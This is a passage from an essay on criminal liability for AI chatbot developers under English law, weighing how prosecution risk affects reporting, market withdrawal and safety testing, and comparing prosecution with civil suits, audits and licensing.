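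The law on omissions makes this worse, since it is usually easier to convict a company for what its chatbot wrote than for the chatbot's refusal to respond. The requirement of gross fault should protect a developer that followed a sensible policy, but a cautious executive might not trust a jury to agree. A regulator could help by publishing a standard for these conversations before a death occurs. Prosecutors could then say that they would not ordinarily charge a company that had followed it. They could also say that abruptly abandoning a suicidal user could count as carelessness.

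The same fear could lead a company to report far too many people to the police, because it might face a manslaughter charge if it failed to report a killer, while most of the harm from a mistaken report would fall on the user. American law already penalises online services that knowingly fail to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The national clearinghouse received about 36 million reports in 2023, and researchers at Stanford University found in 2024 that police struggled to identify the most urgent ones. Reports based on ambiguous conversations would be even harder to sort. People who expected a visit from the police might also stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, that they were in danger.

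A better policy would protect a company from prosecution when a trained reviewer had considered a threat and reasonably decided not to report it, but not when the company employed too few reviewers to read its urgent alerts. For suicidal users, notifying a person they chose in advance is less intrusive than sending the police, although it helps only those who have named someone.

Finally, a developer could withdraw from a country or stop serving some groups of users. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about a month in 2023 after the data protection regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored it after making changes that included an age check. The threat of prosecution is less immediate than such an order, and a large developer is unlikely to leave Britain because of a rarely used offence with a fine it could easily afford. A small company with few British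 users might leave just to avoid paying for legal advice.

Character.AI's restriction on minors is a more realistic example of withdrawal. It probably protected some teenagers and deprived others of something they valued, and some may have moved to services with weaker safeguards. Withdrawal is the right decision if a company cannot make a product reasonably safe for a particular group, but it is a worse result if the company could have fixed the product and stopped serving that group because it was cheaper.

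### How to avoid punishing honest testing

The most serious side effect may be that companies write less down. Internal records of a known risk would strengthen a prosecutor's case, so managers might discuss dangerous test results only by telephone, send every report through lawyers to try to keep it confidential, or not commission the tests at all.

A hypothetical example shows how Arlen's argument would work. Suppose a developer doesn't test its chatbot thoroughly, the chatbot contributes to ten deaths a year, and each death has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a conviction that would cost the company £1 billion. The company's expected loss is £10 million a year. Thorough testing would reduce the deaths to six a year, but the test reports would double the chance of conviction for each death to 0.2 per cent. The expected loss would rise to £12 million a year, plus the cost of testing,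 so the company would be worse off even though testing would save four lives a year.

A larger penalty would strengthen the company's incentive to avoid testing. If a conviction cost £2 billion, the expected loss would be £20 million without testing and £24 million with it, so the incentive would double.

To encourage testing, credit for testing in good faith would have to make a conviction less likely, because a smaller fine would hardly help. If the fine was £20 million and the rest of the loss came from customers and investors, halving the fine would only reduce the expected loss of a company that tests from £12 million to £11.9 million. Ignoring the cost of testing, the company in this example would benefit from testing once the chance of conviction for each death was below about 0.17 per cent.

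Prosecutors could encourage spending on safety through their decisions about whom to charge. They could announce that thorough tests and prompt corrections would count heavily against a prosecution, and that missing tests would count in favour of one. A company that employed a tester but rushed its launch without anyone in charge reading the tester's report of a fault should get little credit. A company that found the same fault, delayed its launch and fixed it should get a great deal of credit, even if the fix later failed.

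Arlen's current views are close to this. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* reports that she opposes a complete defence for companies with compliance programmes, but supports deferred and non-prosecution agreements and the prosecution of responsible officers. A complete defence would be risky in chatbot cases, because a company could buy impressive policies and ignore them. English prosecutors cannot use deferred prosecution agreements for corporate manslaughter, so they would have to rely mainly on the initial decision to charge.

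Some companies might ask for a stronger protection that kept their test results out of court. This would encourage testing, but it would also deprive families and prosecutors of the best evidence against a company that knew about a danger and did nothing. Requiring every developer to test its models for known dangers and keep the results would be better. A company could then no longer reduce its risk of prosecution by staying ignorant, because having no test records would itself be an offence.

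Prosecutors who want to encourage testing should prefer the 2007 Act to gross negligence manslaughter, because under *R v Rose* a manager who stays ignorant of a risk is harder to convict of gross negligence manslaughter.

### Prosecution compared with civil suits, audits and licences

The rushed launch supports Brandon Garrett's preference for regulation over prosecution. A regulator could have required the company to finish its eight weeks of tests before releasing the model, but a prosecutor could act only after someone had died, and would then spend years trying to prove what caused the death.

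| Approach | When it applies | What the authority or claimant must show | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide prosecution | After a death | Criminal fault and causation, beyond reasonable doubt | Condemns the worst conduct | Slow, rare and hard to prove |
| Civil suit | Usually after harm | Liability on the balance of probabilities | Can compensate families and reveal documents | Settlement can leave the facts undecided |
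| Audit or inspection | While the product is in use | Failure to meet a standard | Can find faults before anyone dies | Needs access, expertise and an agreed standard |
| Licence | Before release | Nothing; the company must show that its product qualifies | Can prevent a dangerous launch | Delays useful products and may give false reassurance |

Licensing would give the public the most protection against a rushed launch, but it would be difficult to apply to a product that changes every few weeks. If every change needed approval, a developer might have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous fault. Approval also does not guarantee safety, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. A licence might be reasonable for companion chatbots aimed at children, where the dangers are fairly specific and a delay would do users little harm, but requiring one for every general-purpose model is harder to justify.

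The evidence for audits is better, at least in workplaces. An auditor could inspect a developer several times a year, test the current version of its chatbot, and check whether staff had corrected earlier faults. Arlen's concern about political influence applies here, because a company that pays its auditor or lobbies its regulator may get an easy inspection. Publishing the results would make that harder. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which is a small step in this direction. The number of referrals will not show whether they helped, but an unexpected fall could prompt an investigation.

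Civil suits are more useful than prosecutions for most families, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to deal with dangers that no regulator has thought of. But suits can take years, and damages, like criminal fines, are a weak threat to a company that cannot pay them, as Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows.

Prosecution is a poor way to set ordinary safety standards, but it could make other approaches work better. Schell-Busey and colleagues found the most consistent results when authorities used several measures together. An auditor will get more cooperation if a company knows that concealment could lead to criminal charges. Legislators could make it a crime to give an auditor false test results or to destroy records of dangerous failures. Prosecutors could then charge the company and the responsible manager without having to prove why any user died. They could reserve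 homicide charges for the much rarer cases where a company knew its product was endangering lives, had a practical way to reduce the danger, and kept running the product unchanged.
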